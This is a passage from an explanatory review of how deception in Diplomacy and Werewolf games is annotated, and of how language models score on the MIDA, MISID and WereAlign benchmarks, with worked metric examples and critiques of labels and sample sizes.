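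Senders can label statements that MIDA has to leave out. *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same messages, gives an example of a truthful message from Turkey to an ally: "I'll move to defend against Italy while you move west." Under MIDA's rules this would be NEUTRAL because it concerns a future action, but the Diplomacy player who sent it knows whether the promise is sincere and can say so. The study's example of a lie comes from Italy: "I believe every single message I've sent you all game has been truth". MIDA's rule on opinions might make that NEUTRAL too, because it begins with "I believe".

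Nobody can check the labels. A player may click the wrong button, or persuade herself that a half-truth isn't a lie. Having to declare each lie may also make players more cautious about lying, or more aware that others are lying. *PU-Lie* notes that some messages have no label at all.

The definition of a lie also limits what the senders report. Peskov and colleagues told players that people typically lie by saying what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of how the AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, points out that some top players deceive intentionally without ever saying anything untrue. Under this definition, these players could honestly mark all their messages as truthful.

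The Cicero study therefore asked human players to mark a wider range of behaviour, including broken commitments, lies about other players, hedging about alliances and anything else that felt deceptive. This identifies more deception, but it can also count mistakes as deception, because a player who breaks a commitment may have entered the wrong move.

Only about 4.5 per cent of the Diplomacy messages are lies. This is close to the upper limit of 5 per cent for the Ego4D games, although the two studies count different things. A Diplomacy player needs allies for hours or days and would risk losing them by lying all the time. A game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf is over in minutes, but most of the talk consists of questions and guesses.

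The recipients were poor at spotting the lies. Their F1 score for lies was 22.5 out of 100, about what a player would get by catching one lie in five and being right in one accusation out of four. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which also studies deception in Diplomacy, notes that skilled players learn to recognise an offer that sounds too good to be true, while typical players struggle to.

Peskov and colleagues' best model did about as well as the recipients. It used the earlier messages in the conversation and the balance of power between the two players, and reached an F1 of 27.0 for lies. On macro-F1, which here averages the scores for lies and truthful messages, the recipients scored 58.1 and the model 57.2. Neither the people nor the model did much better than calling every message truthful, which would give a macro-F1 of just under 50.

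## How strategy and hidden intent are labelled

When Anna says "I'm a Villager", a veracity label records that she is lying but not what she hopes to gain. She may want to survive the vote, or to provoke whoever saw her card into revealing it. Researchers have tried several other methods to label purpose. Lai and colleagues label what an utterance does in the argument, such as accusing someone. Lin and colleagues also label the goal a player seems to be hiding. Song and colleagues use the choices of successful players as the correct answers in a multiple-choice test.

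### Six persuasion strategies

Werewolf Among Us has six labels for persuasion strategy. The table shows how often each occurs and, in brackets, how well the annotators agreed on it.

| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example | Ego4D | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity declaration | States their own role | "I'll just come out and say I was a villager" | 293 (0.90) | 1,066 (0.87) |
| Accusation | Claims that someone has a certain role or is playing a certain strategy | "So James might be the werewolf." | 669 (0.74) | 2,830 (0.67) |
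| Interrogation | Asks about someone's role or behaviour | "Who did you rob?" | 695 (0.80) | 3,407 (0.90) |
| Call for action | Urges people to do something in the game | "We shouldn't vote to not kill anyone." | 236 (0.78) | 1,163 (0.71) |
| Defence | Defends themselves, another player or an argument | "I think that you accused me of being a Werewolf very quickly." | 570 (0.62) | 2,696 (0.80) |
| Evidence | Offers facts or information about the game | "If you swapped these two, he is not the werewolf." | 489 (0.75) | 1,740 (0.60) |

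One utterance can have several labels. For example, "I'm a villager and she is the werewolf" is both an identity declaration and an accusation. Utterances that fit none of the six strategies, including discussion of the rules, count as "no strategy".

The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Lai and colleagues report 20,832 YouTube utterances, 37.9 per cent of them without a strategy. That leaves about 12,940 with at least one, but the six strategy counts add up to only 12,902 labels. There should be many more labels than utterances, since some utterances have two or three. In the Ego4D sample that Kang and colleagues used for MIVA, 389 strategic utterances have 512 labels. Perhaps the dataset's headline figure of 26,647 is a count of labels, including "no strategy", in which case the dataset has fewer than 26,647 utterances.

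The figures in brackets are values of Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it allows for chance, but it works with any number of annotators:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the strategies were as common in the material used for this check as in the whole dataset, a second annotator would have agreed with about nine in ten of the first annotator's identity declaration labels on Ego4D utterances, but with only about two in three of the defence labels.

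Three annotators labelled the same dialogues, discussed their disagreements, agreed on a general rule and repeated the process. Lai and colleagues ended this training when alpha reached about 0.6 for every strategy, and the values in the table come from the final round. The annotators then labelled the remaining games independently. Agreement on those games may be lower, because training stopped as soon as agreement was high enough, and chance may have raised the final round's values.

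These labels are fairly easy to verify because annotators don't need to know any player's secrets. Every player can hear that "Who did you rob?" is a question about someone's behaviour. Defence is harder to recognise because it often depends on what was said before. The example in the table answers an accusation, but it could also be the start of a counter-attack.

The same label can also cover very different intentions. "Who did you rob?" is labelled interrogation, though a Villager may ask it to find out where the cards went and a Werewolf may ask it so that he can invent a story that fits. A player who reports the two cards she saw as the Seer gets the label evidence, and so does a player who made the report up. Even a statement that isn't hostile can be labelled an accusation. Lai and colleagues give that label to "Apparently, he's troublemaker", although the Troublemaker is on the village's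 side. A model that predicts all six strategies perfectly would therefore identify how people argue, but not who is trying to deceive whom.

### MISID's two tiers

Lin and colleagues use tiered labels in *MISID* to try to get closer to the player's hidden goal. In the first tier, annotators record the speaker's identity, emotion and its intensity, and whether the utterance is subjective or objective. In the second, they record key events from earlier in the game, confidence, and cross-modal inconsistency, which is a mismatch between the words and what the face, body or voice seems to show. They then link these observations into a chain of evidence about whether the player is lying and why.

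In an invented example, Vera and player 7 are Werewolves in a twelve-player game. On the first night the Werewolves attack player 3, but the Witch, a village role with the power to save one victim, rescues him, so nobody dies. The next day Vera says she has no special power. A day later she announces calmly, while shaking her head slightly, "I'm the Witch, and I saved player 7 on the first night."

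| Tier | What annotators record | Vera's claim |
|---|---|---|
| First | Identity | Werewolf |
| First | Emotion and intensity | Calm, low intensity |
| First | Subjectivity | Objective, since she presents it as a fact |
| Second | Key events | The attack on player 3; her earlier denial that she had a power |
| Second | Confidence | High |
| Second | Cross-modal inconsistency | High, because of the headshake |

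The chain of evidence starts with the attack. Vera helped choose player 3 as the victim, so she knows that nobody needed to save player 7. Her new claim contradicts her denial on the first day, and the headshake seems to contradict it too. The annotators conclude that she is lying. They might then describe her hidden intent as clearing player 7 of suspicion, because the other players will assume that Werewolves don't attack one of their own.

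Some steps in this reasoning are much stronger than others. Vera's role and the attack together prove the lie. The contradiction with her earlier statement is weaker evidence, since a real Witch might also have hidden her power on the first day. The headshake could be a habit.

The label for hidden intent has even weaker support. Vera may care little about player 7 and only want the village to trust her. She may also be trying to provoke the real Witch into objecting, so that the Werewolves know whom to kill next. Her sentence fits all of these goals, she could have more than one of them, and no one can tell from the game log which she had.

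The labelling process makes this harder to judge. Language models drafted the labels, and four people then verified them, reviewed one another's work and checked the channels for consistency. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the four agreed or how many drafts they changed. The risk that annotators anchored on the drafts seems greater for hidden intent than for truth and falsity. An annotator can reject a false claim about the attack by looking at the log. But if the model has written that Vera wants to protect player 7, the annotator cannot use the log to rule that out and can easily accept a fluent explanation.

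The inconsistency labels have a similar problem. Annotators rated inconsistency as high in 1,542 utterances, or 39 per cent. If they already knew that Vera was a Werewolf, they may have noticed a headshake that they would have ignored in a Villager. The inconsistency ratings could then predict lying partly because the annotators were influenced by knowing about the lies. To rule this out, one group of annotators would have to rate inconsistency without knowing the roles.

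Lin and colleagues' paper also has no codebook (the written rules annotators follow when choosing labels). Without one, it is unclear whether "confidence", for instance, means how sure Vera sounds or how sure the annotator is about her. Anyone who wants to use the labels should check the dataset's download page for a codebook or ask the team for one.

### Why *MISID* has so many lies

A rule for the lie label would be especially useful because the share of lies in *MISID* is surprisingly high. Annotators marked 1,771 of the 3,962 utterances (44.7 per cent) as lies and the other 2,191 as truthful. In the Ego4D part of MIDA, Kang and colleagues count only 15.5 per cent of utterances as checkable factual claims. Even if all of those claims were false, the share of lies would be about a third of that in *MISID*.

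Longer utterances explain part of the difference. Utterances in *MISID* last roughly four times as long on average as those in the games that MIDA uses, so they are more likely to contain a lie. If 5 per cent of MIDA's Ego4D utterances were lies, spread at random, and researchers joined the utterances in groups of four, about 19 per cent of the groups would contain at least one lie. Experienced players also seem to lie more than the Ego4D novices, which could raise the figure further.

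*MISID*'s labels suggest that the definition matters more. Annotators marked only 703 of its utterances (17.7 per cent) as objective, which is close to MIDA's share of factual claims. Even if all 703 were lies, the other 1,068 of its 1,771 lies would be subjective. If "subjective" has its usual meaning, most of the lies in *MISID* are opinions, suspicions or expressions of feeling, which MIDA's rulebook labels NEUTRAL.

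The annotators may have counted anything a Werewolf said to keep up a disguise as a lie, but even that may not explain how many statements were labelled as lies. If the four Werewolves in a twelve-player game talk as much as everyone else, labelling everything they say a lie would give only 33 per cent. The label probably also covers bluffs by players on the village side, or else the deceivers talk much more than the other players.

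A broad definition may be reasonable because it could include the deceptive opinions that MIDA misses, but it requires annotators to judge whether a Werewolf who says "I have a bad feeling about Emil" is sincere. The two lie rates measure different things, so they don't show that the players in *MISID* are several times as dishonest.

### The winner's choice as the right answer

For the WereAlign evaluation, Song and colleagues rely on what good players did. Their standard is the most valuable player, or MVP, on the winning side. They build each question in four steps:

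1. They choose a decisive moment and collect what was public at that point, namely the rules, claims about roles, votes, announced deaths and earlier speeches.
2. They give Gemini-2.5-Pro this material with five example questions that annotators wrote, and it generates new questions from the MVP's point of view.
3. Annotators look at what the MVP said and did next and rewrite it as a short description of an action. This is the correct answer.
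4. Gemini generates eight wrong answers, which people then check.

Gemini produces the wrong answers in two ways. In the first, it changes the situation slightly and works out the best move in the changed version. It may swap the assumed roles of one or two players, leave out an important clue, or choose what would help the other side. In the second, it keeps the facts but reasons with a bias, such as trusting a player just because he has been friendly. Both should produce answers that sound sensible but are worse than the MVP's choice.

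One published question comes from the second day of a game with nine players left: three Werewolves, four Villagers and two players with special powers. Player 10 claims to be the Seer and to have found that player 7 is a Werewolf. Player 7 claims to be the Guard, who protects people at night. In fact, player 7 is the Mechanical Wolf, who can make a double kill once the other Werewolves are out of the game.

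The rules of this variant also let a Werewolf "self-bomb", revealing himself, leaving the game and ending the day immediately. Player 7 argues that if he were the double-killing wolf, player 4 could self-bomb today and the Werewolves would already win. He says he must be the Guard because this hasn't happened. He dares the Werewolves to self-bomb and kill player 11, and tells everyone to vote out player 10.

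The question is which strategy would best unify the Werewolves' story. According to the reference answer, player 7 is secretly telling player 4 to self-bomb now and identifying players 10 and 11 as the two with special powers. Player 4 would self-bomb, and the remaining Werewolves would kill one person that night. The other partner would self-bomb the next day, leaving player 7 alone with two more kills, for a total of three kills for two targets.

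Four of the wrong answers come from changing the situation. In one, player 7 self-bombs, which might be sensible if another Werewolf had the double kill but would ruin the plan here. In another, player 4 self-bombs, as in the correct answer, but player 7 openly demands it and uses player 5's earlier self-bomb to make player 10 look guilty. The four answers from biased reasoning are weaker moves, such as voting for player 1 to calm things down for a day.

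The reference answer is a clever reading of the speech and fits player 7's role and ability, but the speech would also make sense as plain self-defence. Player 10 has just accused player 7, and a real Guard might say "if I were guilty, we would already have won", which is the only reason the disguise works. If player 4 self-bombed straight afterwards, that would be good evidence that he took the speech as a signal, though he might have thought of the plan himself.

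The explanation published with the answer adds some doubt because it ends with the claim that the Werewolves mostly need to kill Villagers, while the answer names the two players with special powers as targets. Three kills wouldn't be enough to remove all four living Villagers.

After each game in *Panda Kill*, an expert host who knows all the roles explains the players' bluffs and motives. Most datasets lack this kind of commentary. His account should be better than a stranger's guess, but unless the players told him what they were thinking, it is still his interpretation.

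Winning doesn't prove that a choice was the best one. Song and colleagues themselves criticise the use of win rates because a player who decides badly can still win with strong teammates. Choosing the MVP reduces this problem, but the game was played only once, so nobody knows how the other eight options would have turned out.

It is also unclear how much of the answer key comes from people. Song and colleagues say that annotators derived the correct answers, but in their appendix they instruct the model to generate both the questions and the correct answers from the game record. As with MIDA, Gemini-2.5-Pro is tested against answers it helped produce.

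How far anyone can check an answer depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Basis for the correct answer | Can the game record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Role inference | The player's actual role | Yes, though the clues may have pointed elsewhere |
| Strategic judgement | What the player did next | It confirms the action, but not that it was best |
| Deception reasoning | A logical error or a conflict with the facts | Usually |
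| Counterfactual trade-off | What followed from an action | Only if the action really took place |
| Persuasive statements | The motive that best fits the situation | No |

One question about motives concerns player 2, a Villager who advises the Werewolves to kill player 12 because player 12 would steal the spotlight. The answer options include protecting player 12 through reverse psychology, provoking him into an emotional reaction, and joking with no strategic purpose. The programme was chosen for its entertainment value, so a joke is quite likely, and votes and role cards could not rule it out.

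### Checking what a player meant

Only Vera knows why she claimed to be the Witch, so the most direct check is to ask her. Researchers who film their own games could do this privately, ideally before she learns who won, but those who use old television programmes or YouTube videos usually can't. Even the Diplomacy players who labelled their own lies didn't record why they told them. Vera's answer could still be wrong, because she may have spoken on impulse and found a reason afterwards, or she may prefer an explanation that makes her look clever.

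Later play provides another check on Vera's intent. If she wanted to protect player 7, she should resist votes against him even when this makes her look suspicious. If she wanted to expose the real Witch, the Werewolves should attack whoever disputes her claim. But annotators who have seen the whole game can let the ending influence how they interpret her speech. It would be better to stop the video after her claim and have several people independently write down the intentions they find plausible and the moves they would expect from each. They could then watch the rest and compare their predictions with what happened.

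Labelling intent won't always produce a single answer. Vera might vote against player 7's accuser to save her partner, or because the accuser has begun to suspect her too. When the evidence fits both motives, annotators should record both, and a model that gives either one should get credit.

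## How the benchmark tasks are scored and how models perform

A score of 70 per cent can be good on one of these tests and poor on another, so scores only make sense alongside the task and the result a trivial strategy would get. Answering NEUTRAL every time gets 84.5 per cent of MIDA's Ego4D utterances right, while random guessing on WereAlign's multiple-choice test gets 11.1 per cent.

### The task in MIDA

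For each statement in MIDA, Kang and colleagues give the model a summary of the rules, the conversation so far, and the statement with its speaker and time, but withhold the roles, night actions and votes. The model has to say whether the statement uses each of the six persuasion strategies, label it TRUE, FALSE or NEUTRAL, and briefly explain its choices, though the explanation isn't scored.

The task officially includes a picture and sound along with the transcript, but the main scores for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B come from the transcript alone. These scores therefore measure how well the models read a conversation.

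No model could be expected to score perfectly, because some labels depend on information that the other players don't have either. If Anna says "I'm a Villager" before Boris has revealed what he saw, nothing in the transcript shows that she is lying, but the correct label is still FALSE. Kang and colleagues report no human score on the task, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of an attentive person. People may not score highly, since the Diplomacy players were poor at spotting lies.

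### Accuracy, binary accuracy and F1

Suppose a model labels 20 utterances, and its answers compare with the correct labels like this:

| Correct label | Model answers TRUE | Model answers FALSE | Model answers NEUTRAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| FALSE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| NEUTRAL | 2 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Here it is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.

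Binary accuracy uses only the six statements whose correct label is TRUE or FALSE. The model gets three of them right, so it scores 50 per cent. The name is slightly misleading because the model can still answer NEUTRAL, which counts as wrong. Random guessing among the three labels therefore scores about 33 per cent.

F1 is calculated separately for each label from two other numbers. Precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the statements with that label that the model finds:

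F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model labels five statements TRUE and is right about two, so its precision for TRUE is 40 per cent. There are four TRUE statements in total, so its recall is 50 per cent and its F1 is 44.4. The same calculation gives an F1 of 66.7 for FALSE and 85.7 for NEUTRAL. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three scores, 65.6.

A program that always answers NEUTRAL would have an accuracy of 70 per cent on these utterances, nearly as high as the model's. But its binary accuracy would be zero and its macro-F1 only 27.5, because it would never label an utterance TRUE or FALSE.

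### Scores on MIDA

Kang and colleagues tested 12 models, running the commercial ones between August 2025 and January 2026. Newer models have appeared since. The table gives results on the Ego4D games for seven of the 12 models and for two strategies that need no understanding.

| Model or strategy | Accuracy | Binary accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always NEUTRAL | 84.5 | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
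| Random guessing | 33.5 | 33.1 | 23.7 | Not given |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 27.6 | 51.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 33.9 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.3 | 39.4 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.6 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.7 | 10.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 4.7 | 35.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2 | 68.5 | 34.2 | 0.0 |

The other five are GPT-5-nano, InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. None of the 12 reaches the accuracy of always answering NEUTRAL.

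GPT-4o-mini has the highest binary accuracy of the commercial models, at 39.4 per cent. It labelled 50 of the 127 factual statements correctly, while random guessing got 42. This is weak evidence of skill, since random guessing would get 50 or more right about one time in eleven. The model is clearly better than random guessing at recognising NEUTRAL utterances, which is why its macro-F1 is much higher.

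Llama-3-8B got far more of the 127 correct, with 87, but it identified no lies (its F1 for lies is zero), so all 87 must be TRUE statements. Its F1 for TRUE is only 33.6, which implies that it answered TRUE about 400 times, for roughly half of all utterances. It found most of the true claims by giving that answer so often, including for hundreds of questions, jokes and guesses.

A program that always answers TRUE would also get at least those 87 right. In the strategy breakdown that Kang and colleagues published for the earlier version, true claims outnumber false ones by nearly four to one. If the same ratio holds across the 127 statements, the program's binary accuracy would be nearly 80 per cent. Binary accuracy therefore needs to be read together with the F1 for lies. GPT-4o has the highest F1 for lies of the 12 models, but its score of 29.9 is still low.

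The accuracy column also needs some caution, because it doesn't fit the published F1 scores. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy amounts to 543 correct answers. Fifty of these are factual statements, so it must have recognised 493 of the 692 NEUTRAL ones. Even if it never wrongly labelled another statement NEUTRAL, its F1 for that label could not exceed 83.2, yet the published figure is 88.3. Similarly, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 of 93.0 for NEUTRAL would fit an overall accuracy from 79 to 88 per cent, but not the reported 76.4. If the F1 scores are right, the best models may do about as well as always answering NEUTRAL. The binary accuracies look sound, since all 12 correspond to a whole number of statements out of 127.

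### Why models answer NEUTRAL so often

Most of the models lose points on binary accuracy by answering NEUTRAL to factual claims, most clearly when a player declares a role. In the Ego4D games, only 3.8 per cent of role declarations are NEUTRAL, yet the models' average accuracy on all such declarations is 15.7 per cent, about half that of random guessing.

Kang and colleagues blame cautious training, which they think pushes models towards safe answers, and a lack of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Both are plausible, but the answer options may be part of the problem. Anna knows which card she received, so her claim can't be NEUTRAL. The options don't include "I can't tell", so NEUTRAL is the closest choice for a model that can't determine whether she is lying. The benchmark then marks that answer as though the model had failed to recognise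 that she made a factual claim.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could ask the model first whether the speaker knows if the statement is true, and then how likely it is to be a lie. A model that recognises Anna's claim as factual but puts the probability of a lie at 50 per cent understands the game but lacks evidence. Getting the first question wrong would show a more basic problem.

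### Results that move with the sample

Small changes in the test data can change how the models rank. Kang and colleagues also report scores on the fifth of the Ego4D data that people reviewed to check the labels. Before any corrections, GPT-4o-mini's binary accuracy on this part was 22.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL's was 48.9 per cent, consistent with 10 and 22 correct answers out of 45. On the full set, GPT-4o-mini scored higher, with 39.4 per cent against 33.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL.

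The YouTube scores also changed. In Kang and colleagues' earlier version, with 543 YouTube utterances, GPT-4o scored 15.0 per cent on binary accuracy and 42.1 on macro-F1. With 1,541 utterances, these rose to 28.6 and 54.2, the best macro-F1 on that part of the data. The added games contain more lies about roles, which may be easier for GPT-4o to classify. The team did not fix a particular release of the model, so OpenAI could also have updated it between the two tests. GPT-4o-mini's binary accuracy fell slightly between the same versions, from 37.4 to 34.0.

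### Recognising strategies is easier

Models do better at recognising persuasion strategies. Kang and colleagues calculate an F1 for each of the six strategies and average them. They also report joint accuracy, the share of utterances for which the model gets all six yes-or-no answers right. GPT-4o has the best average F1 on the Ego4D games, 59.0, and a joint accuracy of 63.2 per cent. Always answering "no" would give a joint accuracy of 52.5 per cent, because 52.5 per cent of utterances contain no strategy.

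Scores vary widely around the average. GPT-4o-mini scores 84.4 for identity declarations but 22.2 for defence, and no model exceeds 36.5 for defence on these games. Human annotators agreed least about defence in the Ego4D games, so some of the models' errors may be on utterances that people would disagree about too.

Larger models have no great advantage here. A small text model from Lai and colleagues' 2023 study, trained on labelled games and given the preceding utterances, reaches an average F1 of 61.0. Its training data included many examples of how the annotators use the labels, whereas the newer models were given only a short definition of each.

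### How *MISID* is scored

Lin and colleagues ask the model to identify the speaker's emotion, role and side, decide whether the speaker is lying, explain both decisions, and infer the hidden intent. Video models receive the recordings, while text models receive the dialogue with written descriptions of what can be seen.

Role accuracy averages the marks for identity over N cases:

role accuracy = (1/N) × Σ r(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

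Here yᵢ is the correct role in case i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and r is the mark. A correct role gets full marks, a wrong role on the correct side gets part marks, and anything else gets zero. Lie accuracy is the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers:

lie accuracy = (100/N) × Σ I(yᵢ = ŷᵢ)

I is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The explanations need a different method, because two people can describe the same motive in entirely different words. Lin and colleagues have another language model mark them. This judge compares each explanation with the key facts and the reasoning in the reference answer:

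judged score = (1/N) × Σ (α × Gᵢ + β × Lᵢ)

Gᵢ is the mark for using the right facts, Lᵢ is the mark for sound logic, and α and β are their weights. The same formula gives the scores for identity reasoning, lie reasoning and hidden intent.

For hidden intent there is also a cap. If the model gets zero for the role or gives the wrong answer about the lie, its intent score hᵢ for that case becomes:

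min(τ, hᵢ)

where τ is the highest score allowed after such a mistake.

Suppose a model is asked about Vera, the Werewolf who pretends to be the Witch so that player 7 looks innocent. The model answers that she is the Witch, is telling the truth, and wants to clear player 7. If the judge gives this answer 60 for facts and 80 for logic, with equal weights, the intent score would be 70, but a cap of 30 reduces it to 30. The cap is sensible here because the model found the right goal but misunderstood the situation. If another model names the wrong role on the Werewolf side but correctly says that she is lying, it keeps its full intent score, because partial credit for the role is enough to avoid the cap.

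The numbers in this example are invented. Lin and colleagues do not publish the weights or the cap, or name the judge, which makes the intent scores hard to interpret. On average, the ten text models answer the lying question wrongly in more than half the cases, and the cap applies to the intent score in each of those cases. Their average of 34.2 out of 100 for hidden intent therefore depends heavily on the unpublished cap. The intent score also partly repeats the lie score, so a model that does badly on both has not necessarily failed at two separate skills.

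### Can a language model mark the answers?

A language model is a reasonable choice for judging whether an explanation mentions facts such as the Werewolves' attack on player 3. The judge is given the key facts, so its task is easier than that of the model it marks, which has to work them out from hours of dialogue. Comparing words wouldn't work, because two explanations can make the same point with hardly any words in common, as in "she wants to shield her partner" and "the claim protects player 7".

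Intent is harder to mark. If the reference answer is that Vera wanted to clear player 7, the judge may give a low mark to an answer that she wanted to provoke the real Witch, even though both fit what she said. The judge may also give too much credit to an answer that is long and confident, or phrased like the reference. Language models drafted the reference labels in *MISID*, so a tested model could score higher by writing in a similar style.

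A simple check would be to have two people mark a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's marks. If the judge's marks match each person's about as closely as the two people's marks match each other, its scores are probably usable. Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

The judged scores don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that models often guess the label without understanding why. The text models average 44.25 per cent for detecting lies and 42.51 for explaining them, but the first number is a share of correct answers and the second is an average mark, so a gap of less than two points between them means little. The video models even average higher for identity reasoning than for identity itself, 36.88 against 34.35.

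### Scores on *MISID*

The models tested include GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of Qwen. These are newer than most of the models in MIDA, but they also have successors.

Of the 3,962 utterances, 2,191 are truthful, so always answering "truth" would be right 55.3 per cent of the time if the test covers all of them in their normal proportions. Lie accuracy averages 44.25 per cent for the text models and 45.34 per cent for the video models, both below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Of the 19 results without Lin and colleagues' own framework, only those of Grok-4-Fast (61.54 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (57.69 per cent), both working from text, exceed 55.3 per cent.

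MiniMax-M2.1 is right only 23.08 per cent of the time. Reversing all its answers would give 77 per cent, so the low score is unlikely to be bad luck. More plausibly, the model and the benchmark differ on what counts as a lie. Most of the lies in *MISID* appear to be opinions and expressions of feeling, which a model would label truthful if it counted only false factual claims as lies.

The scores for emotion and subjectivity look much better, but one label dominates each task. Annotators marked 71 per cent of utterances as calm and 82 per cent as subjective, so answering "calm" and "subjective" every time would come fairly close to the text models' averages of 82 and 87 per cent. The claim that models perceive the surface of a conversation well but fail at its strategy rests partly on this imbalance.

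The identity and intent tasks have no trivial strategy that is as obvious. DeepSeek-R1 has the highest role accuracy without the framework, 65.38 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash has the highest score for hidden intent, 49.52. A program that always named the most common role would be a useful comparison for role accuracy, since Villagers and Werewolves usually outnumber players with any one special power.

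### How many cases were scored?

Lin and colleagues do not give the number of cases behind the lie and identity scores, but the scores suggest that it was very small. MiniMax's 23.08 per cent is 6/26, Claude's 57.69 is 15/26, and Grok's 61.54 is 16/26. Of the 19 lie scores without the framework, 13 are multiples of 1/26. Of the 19 identity scores, 17 are multiples of 1/52, as they would be if there were 26 cases and naming the correct side earned half a mark.

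This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that most models were scored on about 26 cases, although the dataset has nearly 4,000 utterances. The remaining scores could be averages over several runs. The emotion and subjectivity scores mostly don't fit this pattern, so they probably come from a larger set.

With so few cases, chance has a large effect. The usual 95 per cent interval for a share p measured on n cases is:

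p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 26, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.25/26) = 0.19

or about 19 percentage points either way. Grok-4-Fast's 61.5 per cent could therefore reflect a true rate anywhere between about 43 and 80 per cent. That range includes both a coin toss and always answering "truth". Claude is just one case behind. The intervals would be somewhat wider still if several cases came from the same player or game.

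The 55.3 per cent for always answering "truth" may also be the wrong comparison. Players keep one role for a whole game, so the 26 cases could be players rather than utterances. The relevant figure would then be the share of players who lied at some point, which is probably much higher than the share of utterances that are lies.

Using about 385 independent cases would narrow the interval to 5 points either way, which would be easy because the dataset has ten times as many labelled utterances.

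### How WereAlign is scored

Song and colleagues test models on text only. The model receives the information that was public at a given moment in a televised game, but not the hidden roles or the host's commentary.

In the speech evaluation, each model answers questions about the game by choosing one of nine answers. The questions test five abilities: role inference, strategic judgement, deception reasoning, persuasive statements and counterfactual trade-offs. An answer in the wrong format counts as an error. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

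The decision evaluation has two more tasks. In vote alignment, the model names a player to eliminate and scores only if the winning side's most valuable player voted for the same person. In opponent-role inference, the model lists the players it identifies as opponents, and this list is compared with the actual roles.

The table gives results in per cent for seven of the 15 models.

| Model | Role inference | Strategic judgement | Deception reasoning | Persuasive statements | Counterfactual trade-offs | Vote alignment | Opponent roles |
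|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.0 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 87.7 | 63.7 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 67.6 | 53.9 | 77.8 | 56.1 | 64.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 79.5 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 51.2 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48.1 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 78.5 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.9 | 43.2 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
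| GPT-5-nano | 28.2 | 38.4 | 23.3 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 | 49.6 |

The other models are GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-4-Scout, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Qwen3. As with the other two benchmarks, newer models have since come out.

Eight of the 15 models average below 50 per cent across the five speech abilities. Even the weakest, GPT-5-nano, averages 31.7 per cent, nearly three times the 11.1 per cent expected from guessing, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random.

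### What the deception questions measure

Scores for deception reasoning range from 23.3 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 69.5 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, with GLM-4.5 second at 58.4. These are much higher than the results for lies in MIDA, but the task is different. In one published question, player 3 says that he will side with player 6 because player 10 wrongly accused him. The model must then identify the greatest deception behind this emotional change. The question presupposes that player 3 is deceiving the others, so the model only has to pick the best explanation. An honest player who changed his mind after an unfair accusation could have made the same speech.

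A high score on such questions shows that a model can understand a deceptive plan once it knows there is one, but not that it would have noticed the deception on its own. Including sincere speeches, with "no deception" as an answer option, would test both abilities.

The models do best on persuasive statements, where Gemini-2.5-Pro gets 87.7 per cent. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models are better at fluent language than at strategic reasoning. These are also the questions whose answers can't be checked against the game record, because they concern private motives. The high scores may simply reflect agreement among models about which motive sounds most natural, and Gemini-2.5-Pro helped write both the questions and the options.

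The model's scores are consistent with that suspicion. It ranks first on all five abilities in the speech evaluation, with an average more than 10 points above the next model's. It ranks second on vote alignment and fifth on opponent roles, where the answers are a recorded vote and the actual role cards. These tasks call for different skills, so the results don't prove that the model has an unfair advantage. Questions written by people or by an untested model would settle whether it has one.

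### How much weight the vote scores can bear

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matches the most valuable player's vote 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 25.5 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. All 15 published vote-alignment scores are rounded multiples of 1/165. Since each model answered five times, this suggests the test has 33 votes, out of more than 240 day-night cycles in the dataset.

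If so, DeepSeek leads Gemini by fewer than two votes per run, and the interval around DeepSeek's score is about 14 points either way. The gap between either of them and GPT-OSS-20B is too large for chance to explain. The standard deviations that Song and colleagues publish are mostly a few points, but they measure how much a model's answers vary when it sees the same questions again, not how much its score would change on other games.

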